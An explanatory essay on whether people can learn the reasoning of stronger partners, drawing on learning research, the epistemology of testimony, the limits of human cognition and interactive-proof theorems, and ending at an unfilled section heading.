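# Can People Absorb the Reasoning of More Capable Partners?

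## What it means to take over an insight from a stronger partner

People do much of their learning with a partner who is better at the task. Pupils learn from teachers, young scientists learn from older ones, chess players study with programs that no human can beat, and some mathematicians now work with language models. What they learn varies a good deal. A student may leave a tutorial with only a correct answer, or may also grasp the idea behind it and be able to use it on a problem the tutor never mentioned.

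A stronger partner here means a person or machine that is clearly better at the task, and an insight means the idea that makes a solution work, as distinct from the solution itself. Whether people can take over insights from stronger partners has no single answer, because a partner can pass on at least four things: an answer, confidence that the answer is right, an understanding of why it is right, or a skill. People often get some of these without the others. A patient can get a correct diagnosis from a doctor without hearing any of the reasoning, and an apprentice can learn a way of handling a chisel that neither he nor his master could put into words.

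### A sum of odd numbers

An example from arithmetic shows the differences. The first n odd numbers add up to n squared, so 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

Suppose a friend who is good at mathematics tells a learner, without explaining why, that the first n odd numbers add up to n². This is testimony, which means the friend says something is true and expects her to believe it. She can now say immediately that the first ten odd numbers add up to 100, and she trusts that answer as much as she trusts her friend.

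She may want better grounds than that. ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) gives the usual proof by induction, which establishes a claim for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first one and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The rule plainly holds for n = 1. Suppose that it holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the new total is n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Anyone who can multiply out a bracket can check this, or leave it to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Either way the learner has verification, meaning that somebody or something has established that the result is correct, but she may still feel that the square is unexplained.

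Adding three dots in an L around two sides of a single dot makes a two-by-two square. Adding five more in a larger L makes a three-by-three square. cs4fn, a computer-science magazine for schools, explains that each new L is the last one with an extra dot on the end of each arm, so it always has two more dots. If the single dot counts as the first L, the Ls contain 1, 3, 5 and so on through the odd numbers, and the first n Ls make a square with n dots along each side.

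The learner might next be asked for 11 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 19. The rule she heard from her friend covers only sums that start at 1. If she has seen the square, she can recognise these five numbers as the five outermost borders of a ten-by-ten square, with a five-by-five square inside them. The answer is therefore 100 minus 25, which is 75, and she has not had to add the five numbers. Some clever learners who had only the rule would think of subtracting one total from another, but they would be supplying an idea that the friend's testimony did not contain.

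The induction proof contains the same idea as the drawing. The term 2n + 1 represents the L-shaped border, with n dots along one side, n along the other and one in the corner, and a reader who sees this gets everything from the proof that the drawing offers. The drawing shows only one particular square, and a viewer who never notices why each border has two more dots than the last misses the idea. What a learner takes from a partner therefore depends on what the learner does with the material as well as on the material, which is a large part of why the question needs experiments.

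### Four tests

A report that people "learned from" a stronger partner could mean any of several things, and four tests pull them apart.

1. Assisted performance: how well does the learner do while the partner is present?
2. Retained gain: after the partner has gone, how much better does the learner do alone, on the same kind of task, than she would have done without the partner?
3. A new problem: can the learner use the same idea on a problem that looks different?
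4. Explanation: can the learner explain the idea to a third person, who was not there?

Assisted performance is the easiest to measure but the least informative about insight, because a learner can do well by copying. A learner whose partner tells them the answer to the sum above is 75 will get full marks whether or not they understand it.

Measuring retained gain requires a comparison with people who had no partner. A learner will usually be better after an hour with a partner, but she might have improved as much by practising alone. The gain can even be negative if the partner did the work she would otherwise have practised on. A positive gain doesn't show that she understood the insight, because she may only have memorised it. A learner who was simply told that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can correctly give 144 as the sum of the first twelve a week later without understanding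 why.

That is why the new problem matters most for judging insight, but what the result shows depends on how new the problem is. ThatsMaths gets the sum of the first n even numbers from the same picture by adding one column to the square, because each even number is one more than the odd number before it. The result is a rectangle of n by n + 1. Someone who understands the L-shapes should manage this with a little thought. It is harder to see that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 makes 64, or four cubed, because those numbers count the small blocks in the successive shells that turn each cube into the next larger one. A learner who fails on the cubes may still have taken over much of the insight, so a study that finds no success on new problems has to report how different they were from the original.

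Asking the learner to explain the insight to a third person guards against another kind of mistake, in which she does the right thing for reasons she could not state or defend. But she can pass by reciting an explanation fluently, so a more convincing version of the test checks what the third person can do afterwards. The test also misses some kinds of knowledge, such as that of the apprentice with the chisel, who fails it although he has certainly learned something.

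All four results depend on the capability gap, which is how much better the partner is than the learner at the task. A pupil's success in learning from a tutor who is one chapter ahead is weak evidence that people can absorb the reasoning of a machine that no human can match.

### Effects with a partner and effects of one

The distinction between the first test and the others is older than language models. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separated the effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with the machine, from the effects *of* it, which remain when the person later works without it. They called these lasting effects a cognitive residue. In *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, Salomon (1998) gives the example of a metronome, distinguishing playing the piano more rhythmically with its aid from coming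 away with a better general sense of rhythm.

Assisted performance measures how well a person does while working with the partner. The other three tests measure what the person retains afterward, by progressively stricter standards.

What a person retains from working with a machine matters when they have to judge whether the machine is right or carry on without it, because the outcome then depends on what they themselves know. Salomon and colleagues, in a passage reproduced on the blog Wisdom of the Hands (2010), point out that people usually treat ability as the property of one person's mind, whereas in such a partnership the joint system carries out the intellectual task. Perkins (1993) went further and concentrated on "effects with", meaning what a person achieves while using the machine. He treated the person and the surrounding people, notes and tools together as the thing that thinks.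 On that view, a person who solves more problems with a machine has become more capable in the only sense that counts, even if they retain nothing. This is reasonable for long division, but less so in the two situations above.

Salomon and his colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the learner's "mindful engagement" in the partnership, so the same tool might leave a large residue in one user and none in another. In 1998 Salomon worried that the residue could also be harmful. Students who spent their time hopping between loosely connected pages might come to organise their own knowledge just as loosely, a possibility he called the Butterfly Defect. He admitted that research had not yet settled the question.

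He also described a residue that the four tests can easily miss. A student might get better at asking intelligent questions or redirecting an unproductive search. These are real gains in the person, but they show up mainly as better assisted performance in the next partnership, so a test taken without a partner will not detect them.

### Help within reach

Whether people learn anything lasting from help may depend on how far it goes beyond what they can already do. The best-known version of this idea comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, published in this English translation long after his death, Vygotsky (2017) asks the reader to imagine two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems two years beyond that level. The other, with similar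 help, gets only six months beyond it. Tests of what children can do alone would rate the two as equal, which Vygotsky thought was plainly wrong.

Vygotsky defined the zone of proximate development as the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. Most readers know it as the zone of proximal development, from the 1978 English version. New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development* reprints that version, in which the help can come from adults or from "more capable peers". Vygotsky held that a child will be able to do alone tomorrow what the child can do with help today, so in the terms used above, he expected assisted performance to predict retained gain.

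Vygotsky thought it futile to teach children only what they have already mastered, because good teaching runs ahead of development, but he also thought it could run only so far ahead. He drew on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with animals, which suggested that an animal can imitate only what already lies within its powers, and he concluded that imitation is "closely bound up with understanding". Children can do more by imitating than they can do alone, he thought, but not without limit. If he is right, a stronger partner can help a learner only with what she can nearly do alone, and she should fail at anything harder even with help. She could still copy out an answer, though, which is one more reason to distrust assisted performance when the partner can simply hand the solution over.

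The two seven-year-olds illustrate the idea but don't test it. Vygotsky was writing about children, and he doubted that adults learn in the same way. He said that teaching a child to write changes how the child thinks, while teaching an adult to type only adds a skill. Gillen (2000) writes in *Versions of Vygotsky* that educators have read him selectively, and that he probably did not consider the zone of proximal development important or original. For adults working with machines, the zone is best treated as a hypothesis that later evidence could support or refute.

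The zone is also a distance between the learner and the task, which is easily confused with the gap in capability between the learner and the partner. A grandmaster can teach a beginner how to fork two pieces with a knight because the lesson is well within the beginner's reach, even though the gap between the two players is enormous. Difficulty arises when the thing worth learning is itself far beyond what the learner can do.

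Vygotsky's text also contains some early evidence for treating the new problem as a separate test. He cites experiments by Robert Woodworth and Edward Thorndike in which adults who had succeeded in exercises with short lines then failed with long ones. Thorndike inferred that the mind is a collection of many special abilities, and that practice in one helps another only where the two share common elements. Kurt Koffka argued instead that a child who learns one operation also grasps a principle that applies more widely, and so takes two steps in development for one step in learning. Vygotsky suspected that how far learning spreads varies by school subject and that no single formula would cover it.

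### The hope of augmentation

The founders of interactive computing expected machines to enlarge human thought, but had different ideas of how. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) started from a record of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once calculated for several hours to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He conceded that a sample of one was inadequate, but drew from it a division of labour in which computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insights, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

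In that scheme the human has the insight, so nobody has to take it over from a partner. Licklider could arrange things this way because he expected the computer to hold "a clearly secondary status" in such matters as diagnosis and recognising what is relevant. He did not expect this to last, and he was willing to grant that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the partnership before then might last for 15 years of use, or 10, or 500. He offered no theory of what people would understand after it ended.

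Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, came closer to the present question because he made comprehension part of the goal. He defined augmenting a person's intellect as increasing her capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it as far as she needed to, and derive solutions. He hoped people would solve problems that had seemed insoluble and gain a useful degree of comprehension in situations that had been too complex to grasp. He listed training among the means, alongside machines, language and methods. He also imagined an architect whose computer stored a building's design on tape together with the reasoning behind it. This was an early form of the explanation test, since another architect could later explore the reasoning from the tape instead of learning it from a teacher, and could add notes.

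Engelbart wrote that the human mind neither learns nor acts "by large leaps", but by steps that each depend on the ones before. People can solve problems far larger than any single step because their tools and methods break the problems down. This suggests that a teacher could get a learner past Vygotsky's limit by teaching her intermediate ideas that lead up to the one out of reach. The odd numbers example can easily be taught this way in three or four steps. It is much less obvious that every idea can be, or that a person would have time to learn all the steps leading to a very hard one.

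These starting points lead to conflicting expectations about stronger partners. If Engelbart's steps can always be found, any competent learner can take over an insight that the partner explains well enough. Constructivists in education expect the learner to have to rebuild the idea for herself whatever the partner says, which Salomon sums up with a borrowed slogan, "children don't get ideas; they make ideas". Transfer means that the learner gains an insight she can then use without the partner. Anyone who reads the zone of proximal development as a hard limit will expect transfer to fail beyond some gap in ability, however good the explanation and however willing the learner. Others think verification is enough, since people can rely on a result that has passed a sound check even if nobody knows why it is true.

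## Philosophical arguments about telling, understanding and the limits of human thought

Epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge, mostly accept that a speaker can give a hearer knowledge by telling her something. Many of them deny that telling can also give her understanding, a view that resembles the slogan that children make ideas rather than get them. If they are right, someone who listens to a stronger partner must always do the decisive part of the work herself. Other philosophers have asked whether some truths are so far beyond human minds that no amount of work or help would let us grasp them.

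### Knowing on someone's word

Learning a fact from another person usually requires little of the hearer. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and gets an honest, correct answer, normally comes to know where the hotel is. Philosophers disagree about what else she needs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main positions. Reductionists think she needs independent reasons to consider the stranger reliable, while non-reductionists think she may believe him as long as she has no reason to doubt what he says. Neither position requires her to see for herself why the answer is true.

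Understanding seems harder to pass on by telling than knowledge is. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) quotes three philosophers who hold this view, though it goes on to argue against them. Linda Zagzebski held that one person can give another understanding only indirectly, when a good teacher "recreate[s] the conditions that produce understanding" and hopes that the student will acquire it too. Alison Hills wrote that a speaker's word can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to acquire understanding. Duncan Pritchard gave the best-known example, in which he imagines telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard thinks he can hardly understand why the house burned down.

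Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, sharpens the contrast by stating it as two principles. The principle for knowledge is that if a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word with no reason for doubt, the hearer knows it too. Philosophers have found counterexamples, but they are peculiar, such as a man so infatuated with his neighbour that he would believe her whatever the evidence. The matching principle for understanding fails in ordinary lectures. Gordon recalls a course on Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, the view that every mental event is a physical event although no strict laws connect the two. The professor understood the view well and explained it accurately, and the students believed the explanation. Many of them still didn't understand it, and Gordon did only after going home and drawing several diagrams.

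So trusting an expert who understands is not enough for understanding. The harder matter is why.

### Effort, trust and ability

The most familiar argument that telling cannot pass on understanding is that understanding takes effort. A hearer can receive a fact passively, but understanding is an achievement, and nobody can achieve something on another person's behalf. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, disputes both parts of this contrast. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it immediately understands what happened, without any real achievement. Learning a plain fact from somebody can also be hard. A patient listening to a specialist has to have the right concepts, work out what the doctor means, and judge whether to believe it.

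Boyd adds that what counts as easy depends on the listener. In his baseball example, a pitcher deliberately throws four balls out of the batter's reach, which gives the batter first base for free. A friend explains that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. That explanation is enough for a lifelong fan who had lost track of the batting order. A newcomer can't make sense of it until she learns what the pitcher's team gives up and what it avoids by allowing the free base.

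Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, offers a model of why this should be so. She describes what a person believes as a web of beliefs and the relations among them. A new fact fails to make sense when the person could not have derived it from the web, when it contradicts something already there, or when it connects to nothing. To understand it, the person has to add a link or some missing information, or give up an old belief. The same explanation can therefore help one listener understand and not another. On this account, the pessimists are right that most explanations differ from most facts, but the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as the hearer's background grows. Vygotsky made a similar claim about help within a child's reach, but he expected a limit.

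*Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2020), a second article by the same philosopher, rejects the argument from effort and two others, from trust and from grasping. The argument from trust is roughly that someone who accepts a claim on trust bases it on the speaker's reliability, while someone who understands the claim bases it on the reasons that make it true. She apparently cannot do both, so she stops relying on the speaker as soon as she understands.

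Hazlett replies by listing what is distinctive about taking somebody's word. The hearer would drop the belief if the speaker turned out to be unreliable. If others ask for evidence, she can refer them to the speaker, and if the belief proves false, she can blame him. Hazlett thinks all of this can also be true of a person who understands something because someone explained it to her.

Hazlett's reply works poorly for the sum of odd numbers. A learner who has seen how the L-shaped borders build up a square would not give up the idea if she discovered that her friend was a fraud, and she would answer a doubter by drawing the square. Hazlett in fact leaves mathematics aside, together with morality, art and religion. His reply works better for climate science, where a pupil may understand for herself how greenhouse gases would warm the planet and still depend on other people for the measurements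 showing that they do. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* describes another kind of trust, in which the hearer agrees to try out the speaker's theory without necessarily believing it. This kind of trust is easily compatible with understanding, and a student probably needs a lot of it before a difficult subject starts to make sense.

The argument from grasping usually depends on a claim about ability. Hills holds that a person who grasps the relation between a claim and its reason has that relation under her control, meaning that she can explain it, follow other people's explanations of it and draw conclusions about similar cases. Hills thinks this control comes from practice. Malfatti gives the example of backstroke, where a listener beside the pool may follow and believe every instruction and still be unable to swim.

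Hazlett answers that such abilities result from understanding but are not part of it. A person can predict what a climate policy would do because she already understands why the climate is changing. He also doubts that abilities always take practice, citing the chef Jacques Pépin's trick for telling when meat is done. If you lightly touch your index finger to your thumb, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger makes it feel like medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. A cook who reads this can test a steak correctly the first time.

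The trick works, though, because the cook can already tell degrees of firmness by touch, so Pépin only has to connect that ability to another she already has. This is another example of what Boyd calls easy understanding. A student who can repeat a lecture but do nothing with it has not understood it, whether ability is part of understanding or a reliable result of it. The argument from ability therefore gives a good reason to test people on new problems, but it doesn't show that telling can never produce the ability.

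### What a speaker can supply

Greco believes that a speaker can supply much more than the pessimists allow. *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* (Greco, 2018) updates an idea of Aristotle's and defines understanding as systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another. For example, a house may have burned down because there was an explosion, because it was made of wood, and because the owner wanted the insurance money. Someone who knows more of these dependences, and more basic ones, understands the fire better. A speaker can state each of them, so Greco regards a course of history lectures as a very long piece of testimony that can transmit understanding. On his account, Pritchard's son needs only to be told more about electric current, heat and dry timber.

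Gordon's classmates are an obvious difficulty, because their professor had presumably stated the connections as well. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows what might have gone wrong. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and accepts that if they are true the conclusion must be true, but he declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding statements of this kind forever without forcing him to. The pessimists are right that, however much a speaker spells out, the hearer has to make the last connections herself.

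But the same is true of ordinary knowledge. Hazlett notes that knowing a fact requires the ability to draw its obvious consequences, and no speaker can transmit that ability. Someone who knows that the train leaves at nine, for example, must be able to gather that it does not leave at ten. Since knowledge and understanding both require this last step, the difference is that understanding usually needs many more such steps, each of which may fail.

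Greco also explains why telling seems inadequate. Good teachers want students to understand a subject, but also to become able to find things out themselves. Chemistry students, for example, repeat experiments mainly to learn how to run them, since they could read the results in a book. On this view, the pessimists wrongly infer that students do not gain understanding from lectures because lectures do not teach them to do this kind of work.

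The optimists' boldest claim is that a speaker can produce understanding in others that she lacks herself. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, imagines a school science teacher, Lilith, who privately denies that people are causing climate change. When the principal asks her to give a seminar on the subject, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, learns how the parts of the theory fit together, and teaches it conscientiously without revealing her opinion. She can answer the pupils' questions about why sea levels are rising, and when she sees a glacier she can say what the theory predicts for it.

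Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but does not understand climate change, because she rejects the theory that explains it. Her pupils think she is sincere, so they believe the theory as well as understand it, and they gain an understanding of climate change that she lacks.

A sceptic could object that Lilith understands climate change but refuses to believe in it. Malfatti has two replies. If understanding requires true beliefs about the subject, Lilith's false ones disqualify her. If it requires only that a person's beliefs hang together, she still fails, because she keeps a weaker account while having no answer to the stronger one. Even so, the case is narrower than the claim first sounds, because it does not show pupils learning from a speaker who cannot follow her own explanation. Lilith already grasps all the connections that make up the insight. She lacks only belief,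 which is the easiest ingredient for a trusted teacher to produce in a class. Malfatti says explicitly that the speaker must understand the theory involved.

### What "transmit" means

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as transmission. Hazlett thinks pessimists use an "overly simple model of testimony", in which a speaker asserts something and the hearer believes it. Real exchanges also include storytelling, showing and explaining. A person might point to a picture and say that millipedes look like that. Alfred Hitchcock reportedly explained suspense by saying that a bomb under a table creates only surprise if it goes off, but suspense if it doesn't. Explanations are often conversations in which the hearer asks questions and objects to the answers. Hazlett says philosophers can stipulate that none of this is testimony, but then the claim that testimony cannot transmit understanding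 becomes uninteresting.

Pessimists accept that conversation helps. Gordon says a speaker can, among other things, prompt new true beliefs in a hearer, get her to drop false ones, point out connections and remove whatever is blocking her. The evidence comes from counselling, where much of the help takes the form of questions, and Gordon argues that a question is not testimony. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, which gives the hearer second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. An optimist could accept nearly all of that distinction and dispute only the labels.

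The word also suggests that the hearer receives what the speaker had, which is often untrue even when the teaching goes well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses Catherine Elgin's example of a young child who learns that human beings descended from apes. A biologist would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Elgin thinks the child still understands something about evolution. If so, the teacher has succeeded by giving the child an idea that the teacher does not hold.

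Speaking of transfer instead avoids most of this verbal disagreement, because transfer depends on what the hearer can do alone afterwards, not on how she became able to do it. Zagzebski's good teacher and Greco's lecturer both achieve transfer. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person who understands because of an explanation continues to depend on the explainer, and the answer seems to vary by subject. They also disagree about how much an explanation leaves hearers of different backgrounds to work out for themselves. That question is largely factual, and thought experiments about burnt houses cannot settle it.

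### Three ways for a truth to be out of reach

If how easy a truth is to understand depends on the hearer, there might be truths that no explanation could make easy for any human. People who suspect this tend to treat at least three different obstacles as one.

A mind may be unable to form a concept it needs to understand a truth. A dog, for example, cannot be taught to wonder whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. The reasoning may also be too large to hold in memory, as it is for almost anyone who tries to multiply two twenty-digit numbers mentally. Or it may take longer than a lifetime to follow. A reader who checked one line of a proof every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need roughly 950 years to check a billion lines.

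How much a stronger partner can give someone depends on which of these obstacles she faces. Hazlett points out that a hearer must have the concepts in a statement before she can believe it, so a person who cannot form the concept cannot learn the answer even by being told it. The reader of the billion-line proof may know exactly what the theorem means and have excellent grounds for believing it, if a trustworthy program has checked every line. But she does not know why it is true, and mathematicians disagree about whether a text that nobody can follow counts as a proof.

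### Closed minds and mysteries

Colin McGinn was pessimistic about the concepts people can form. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that are closed to a rat, and a person may be able to grasp properties that are closed to a monkey. McGinn saw no reason to rule out minds that could grasp properties closed to people.

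McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People are aware of their own consciousness through introspection, but they can't learn about the brain that way, and a surgeon looking at a patient's brain doesn't perceive the patient's consciousness. Scientists can postulate things that nobody perceives, such as electrons, but McGinn thought that they do so to explain what they perceive, and that they build the new concepts by extending those they got from perception. He thought this method would never lead them to a concept that connects the brain to consciousness. He believed that the missing property is perfectly natural, not miraculous, and that a differently constructed mind might find it simple. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, note that he also counted the self and free will among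 the things to which humans are closed.

The weak step in McGinn's argument is his account of how scientists form concepts. Physicists have arrived at ideas, such as curved spacetime, that are very far from anything people perceive, and it is hard to predict how much further concepts can be extended. McGinn can reply that all of these ideas still concern things in space, which he thinks is the problem. His argument is therefore strongest for consciousness. It gives little reason to expect that questions in mathematics or engineering are closed to human understanding, since anyone who studies a problem in those fields can usually grasp its terms.

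In the 1970s Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first asked. He expected some mysteries to be permanent for human beings, and his reason was biological. The inborn structure that lets a child learn a human language quickly, from little evidence, also prevents her from learning some other conceivable languages in that way. He thought that whatever makes people good at finding some kinds of theory must likewise put other kinds out of their reach. He has often remarked that a rat can learn its way through many mazes but not one in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers.

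This makes it plausible that human thought has limits, since an evolved organ with none would be very surprising, but it doesn't identify any particular limit. For most of history, biological inheritance would have looked like a mystery, but it turned out to be a problem that nobody had yet found a way to approach. The rat is also a poor model for humans, who write things down and go to school. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, accepts the evolutionary starting point but objects that philosophers leave it unclear how biology constrains scientific theories, and then often conclude without justification that parts of the world are closed to us.

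### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that such closed regions exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Human beings can do the same, if only by following instructions with pencil and paper. Another kind of mind might be faster or have a larger memory, but it could not perform any operation that a human could never perform, and people can build machines to make up the difference.

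Deutsch thinks that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and he sees no built-in limit to this process. To him, the idea that other minds could explain a world that human minds never could is little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

The argument from computation falls short because a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. Suppose a clerk works through, by hand, a program that reproduces a brilliant physicist's thinking. After millions of years he writes down the physicist's conclusion, but he need not have understood any of it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a similar case, a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. One can accept the point about the clerk without accepting everything Searle concluded from his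 own example.

Deutsch can say that people are universal at explaining rather than at executing. But that claim rests on his account of guessing and criticism, and the theorem about computers does not support it. A process with no known limit may still have one, or may be very unlikely ever to reach a particular idea.

Deutsch largely agrees with the pessimists about memory and time. He accepts that unaided people run out of both, and he relies on machines to supply more. "Given enough time" is also a generous condition, because what humanity could explain in an unlimited future is very weak evidence of what one person can learn from a colleague by the end of the month.

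### Minds with tools and other people

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "understanding". People may be unable to represent the correct answer to a question, which Vlerick and Boudry call representational closure, or they may be able to represent it but not grasp it intuitively, which is psychological closure. They argue that McGinn wrongly infers the first from the second. People might write down the true theory of consciousness, test it and use it, and still find it baffling.

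One example is quantum mechanics, which Malfatti mentions as a theory that leaves open what the world is like at the unobservable level, although physicists can reason within it and use it to make predictions.

The sum of cubic shells, 1 + 7 + 19 + 37, has a four-dimensional counterpart that shows what notation can do. The numbers 1, 15, 65 and 175 add up to 256, or 4⁴, because they count the blocks in the successive shells of a four-dimensional cube. Nobody can picture those shells, but they are easy to count with algebra, because (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴ = 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1, which gives 15, 65 and 175 for n = 1, 2 and 3. A person who compares this formula with the 2n + 1 blocks of the L-shaped border and the 3n² + 3n + 1 of the ordinary cube can even say what the terms stand for. They are the slabs, the strips where slabs meet, and so on down to the single block in the corner. She then understands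 a fair amount of why the sum works, even though she can't picture it. Good notation can therefore move the line between representing an answer and understanding it.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, make a general case for optimism about the limits of human thought. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* puts the argument more simply. People cannot detect X-rays or gravitational waves with their senses alone but can with instruments, and instruments for thinking may extend the mind in a comparable way. Because such aids can be combined in an open-ended number of ways, *The end of science* argues that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination would bring people closer to a solution.

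Nobody could meet that demand, so it may be unfair. The optimists have not shown that some combination will work for every question either. The comparison with instruments is also weaker for concepts than for memory. An X-ray detector turns something invisible into a picture or a click, which people could already perceive. A comparable aid to thought would have to express the missing concept using concepts people already have, and McGinn claims this is impossible for consciousness.

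There is a very strong case that people can overcome the limits of memory. With pencil and paper, a person can do a twenty-digit multiplication by storing the intermediate results and attending to only a few digits at a time. Understanding may need more than storage, since someone can follow each line of a long written argument and still have no sense of the whole. The remedy is usually a new idea that combines many steps into one. Adding up the first million odd numbers at one a second would take more than eleven days, but someone who sees that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² needs only a moment. Limits of memory or time may therefore block one way of reaching a truth but not another, although this doesn't show that a short way always exists.

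A group can read a proof that is too long for one person to read in a lifetime, but its members must then rely on one another's testimony. At the rate given above, a team of a thousand could read the billion-line proof in about a year. Each reader would understand her own million lines and have to take the other 999 million on her colleagues' word. If telling transmits knowledge more readily than it transmits understanding, as nearly everyone in the first debate agrees, then every member of the team could come to know that the theorem is true without any of them being able to say why.

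## Mathematical results on checking and teaching between unequal minds

Computer scientists have proved how much one party can find out from another that can compute vastly more and may be lying. This is a harder case than that of a reader who takes most of a long proof on the word of colleagues about as capable as she is. Other computer scientists have worked out how many examples a teacher needs to convey a rule to a learner. These theorems about idealised machines hold for anything that meets their assumptions, but people meet some of those assumptions rather badly.

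### Questioning a prover who can compute anything

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described a conversation between two parties called an interactive proof. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins but can do only a modest amount of work, usually defined as polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The prover must be able to convince her almost every time if a claim is true, but no prover, however clever or dishonest, may have more than a tiny chance of convincing her if it is false. She doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works, as long as her coin tosses are random.

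*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives the best-known example. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same except for how the dots are labelled, meaning that the dots can be paired off so that two dots are joined in one graph exactly when their partners are joined in the other. Six dots in a ring and six dots in two separate triangles are not isomorphic, although both graphs have six lines and every dot has two neighbours. This is easy to see with six dots, but with twenty there are about 2.4 billion billion ways of pairing them off.

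To prove that two large graphs are the same, the prover can simply show the verifier a pairing that works, and she can check it line by line. It is much less obvious how to prove that they differ, since the prover can't show her a pairing that doesn't exist. Goldreich and colleagues knew of no short written proof that would always do the job, but a conversation does it easily:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
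2. She relabels its dots at random and sends the prover this scrambled copy.
3. The prover tells her which of the two graphs the copy came from.
4. She compares the answer with her coin toss.

If the graphs differ, the copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited power can always tell which. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so a lying prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. Someone who cannot tell two wines apart could use the same method to test a friend who claims he can, by secretly pouring one of them and asking which it is.

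The method depends on the verifier's coin tosses. Without them, the prover could predict all her questions and write out the whole conversation beforehand, so talking would gain her nothing over reading a written proof. She also learns surprisingly little from the prover, since each correct answer only tells her the result of a coin toss she made herself. She ends up practically certain that the graphs differ, but she doesn't learn how they differ.

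### The theorem IP = PSPACE

*Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University, lists results from 1987 suggesting that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. Three results within a month at the end of 1989 overturned that expectation. The last, dated 26 December and published as *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), showed that the claims a prover can establish in an interactive proof (IP) are exactly those a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE).

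Games are the usual illustration. Lyuu (2006) presents one in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and one of them wins if the formula comes out true. The problem is to determine whether that player can force a win. With 100 variables, the game can go in about 10³⁰ ways. A computer could play through them one at a time, reusing the same memory, but it would never finish in practice. Shamir's theorem implies that a verifier who could not search all these games can still find out whether that player can force a win, with a negligible risk of error, by questioning a prover who can search them. Barrington and Maciel (2000) call this surprising in *Lecture 14*.

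Mittmann (2006) explains the proof in detail. The proof starts by turning the logical formula into arithmetic, and its central trick is easiest to see with a very long sum. Suppose the prover states the total of an expression in 100 variables, summed over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The verifier can't add 2¹⁰⁰ terms herself, so she asks for a formula in the first variable alone, which the prover gets by summing over the other 99. She puts in 0, then 1, and checks that the two results add up to the stated total. If the stated total is false but the check succeeds, the formula must be false too.

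Next she picks a random number from a range of, say, a billion, substitutes it into the formula, and asks the prover to justify the result. If no power in the formula is higher than ten, a false formula can agree with the true one at no more than ten numbers, so a prover that sent a false formula has almost certainly committed itself to another false value. The new claim has one variable fewer. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier can work out the last value herself. The chance that she accepts a false claim is at most about one in a million.

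The verifier now has an answer and excellent grounds for believing it, which is all many people want from an expert. But she is no better a player than before, and would need the prover again for a new formula. The theorem has also encouraged later proposals in which two AI models debate in front of a human judge, who acts as the verifier.

### Certainty and nothing else

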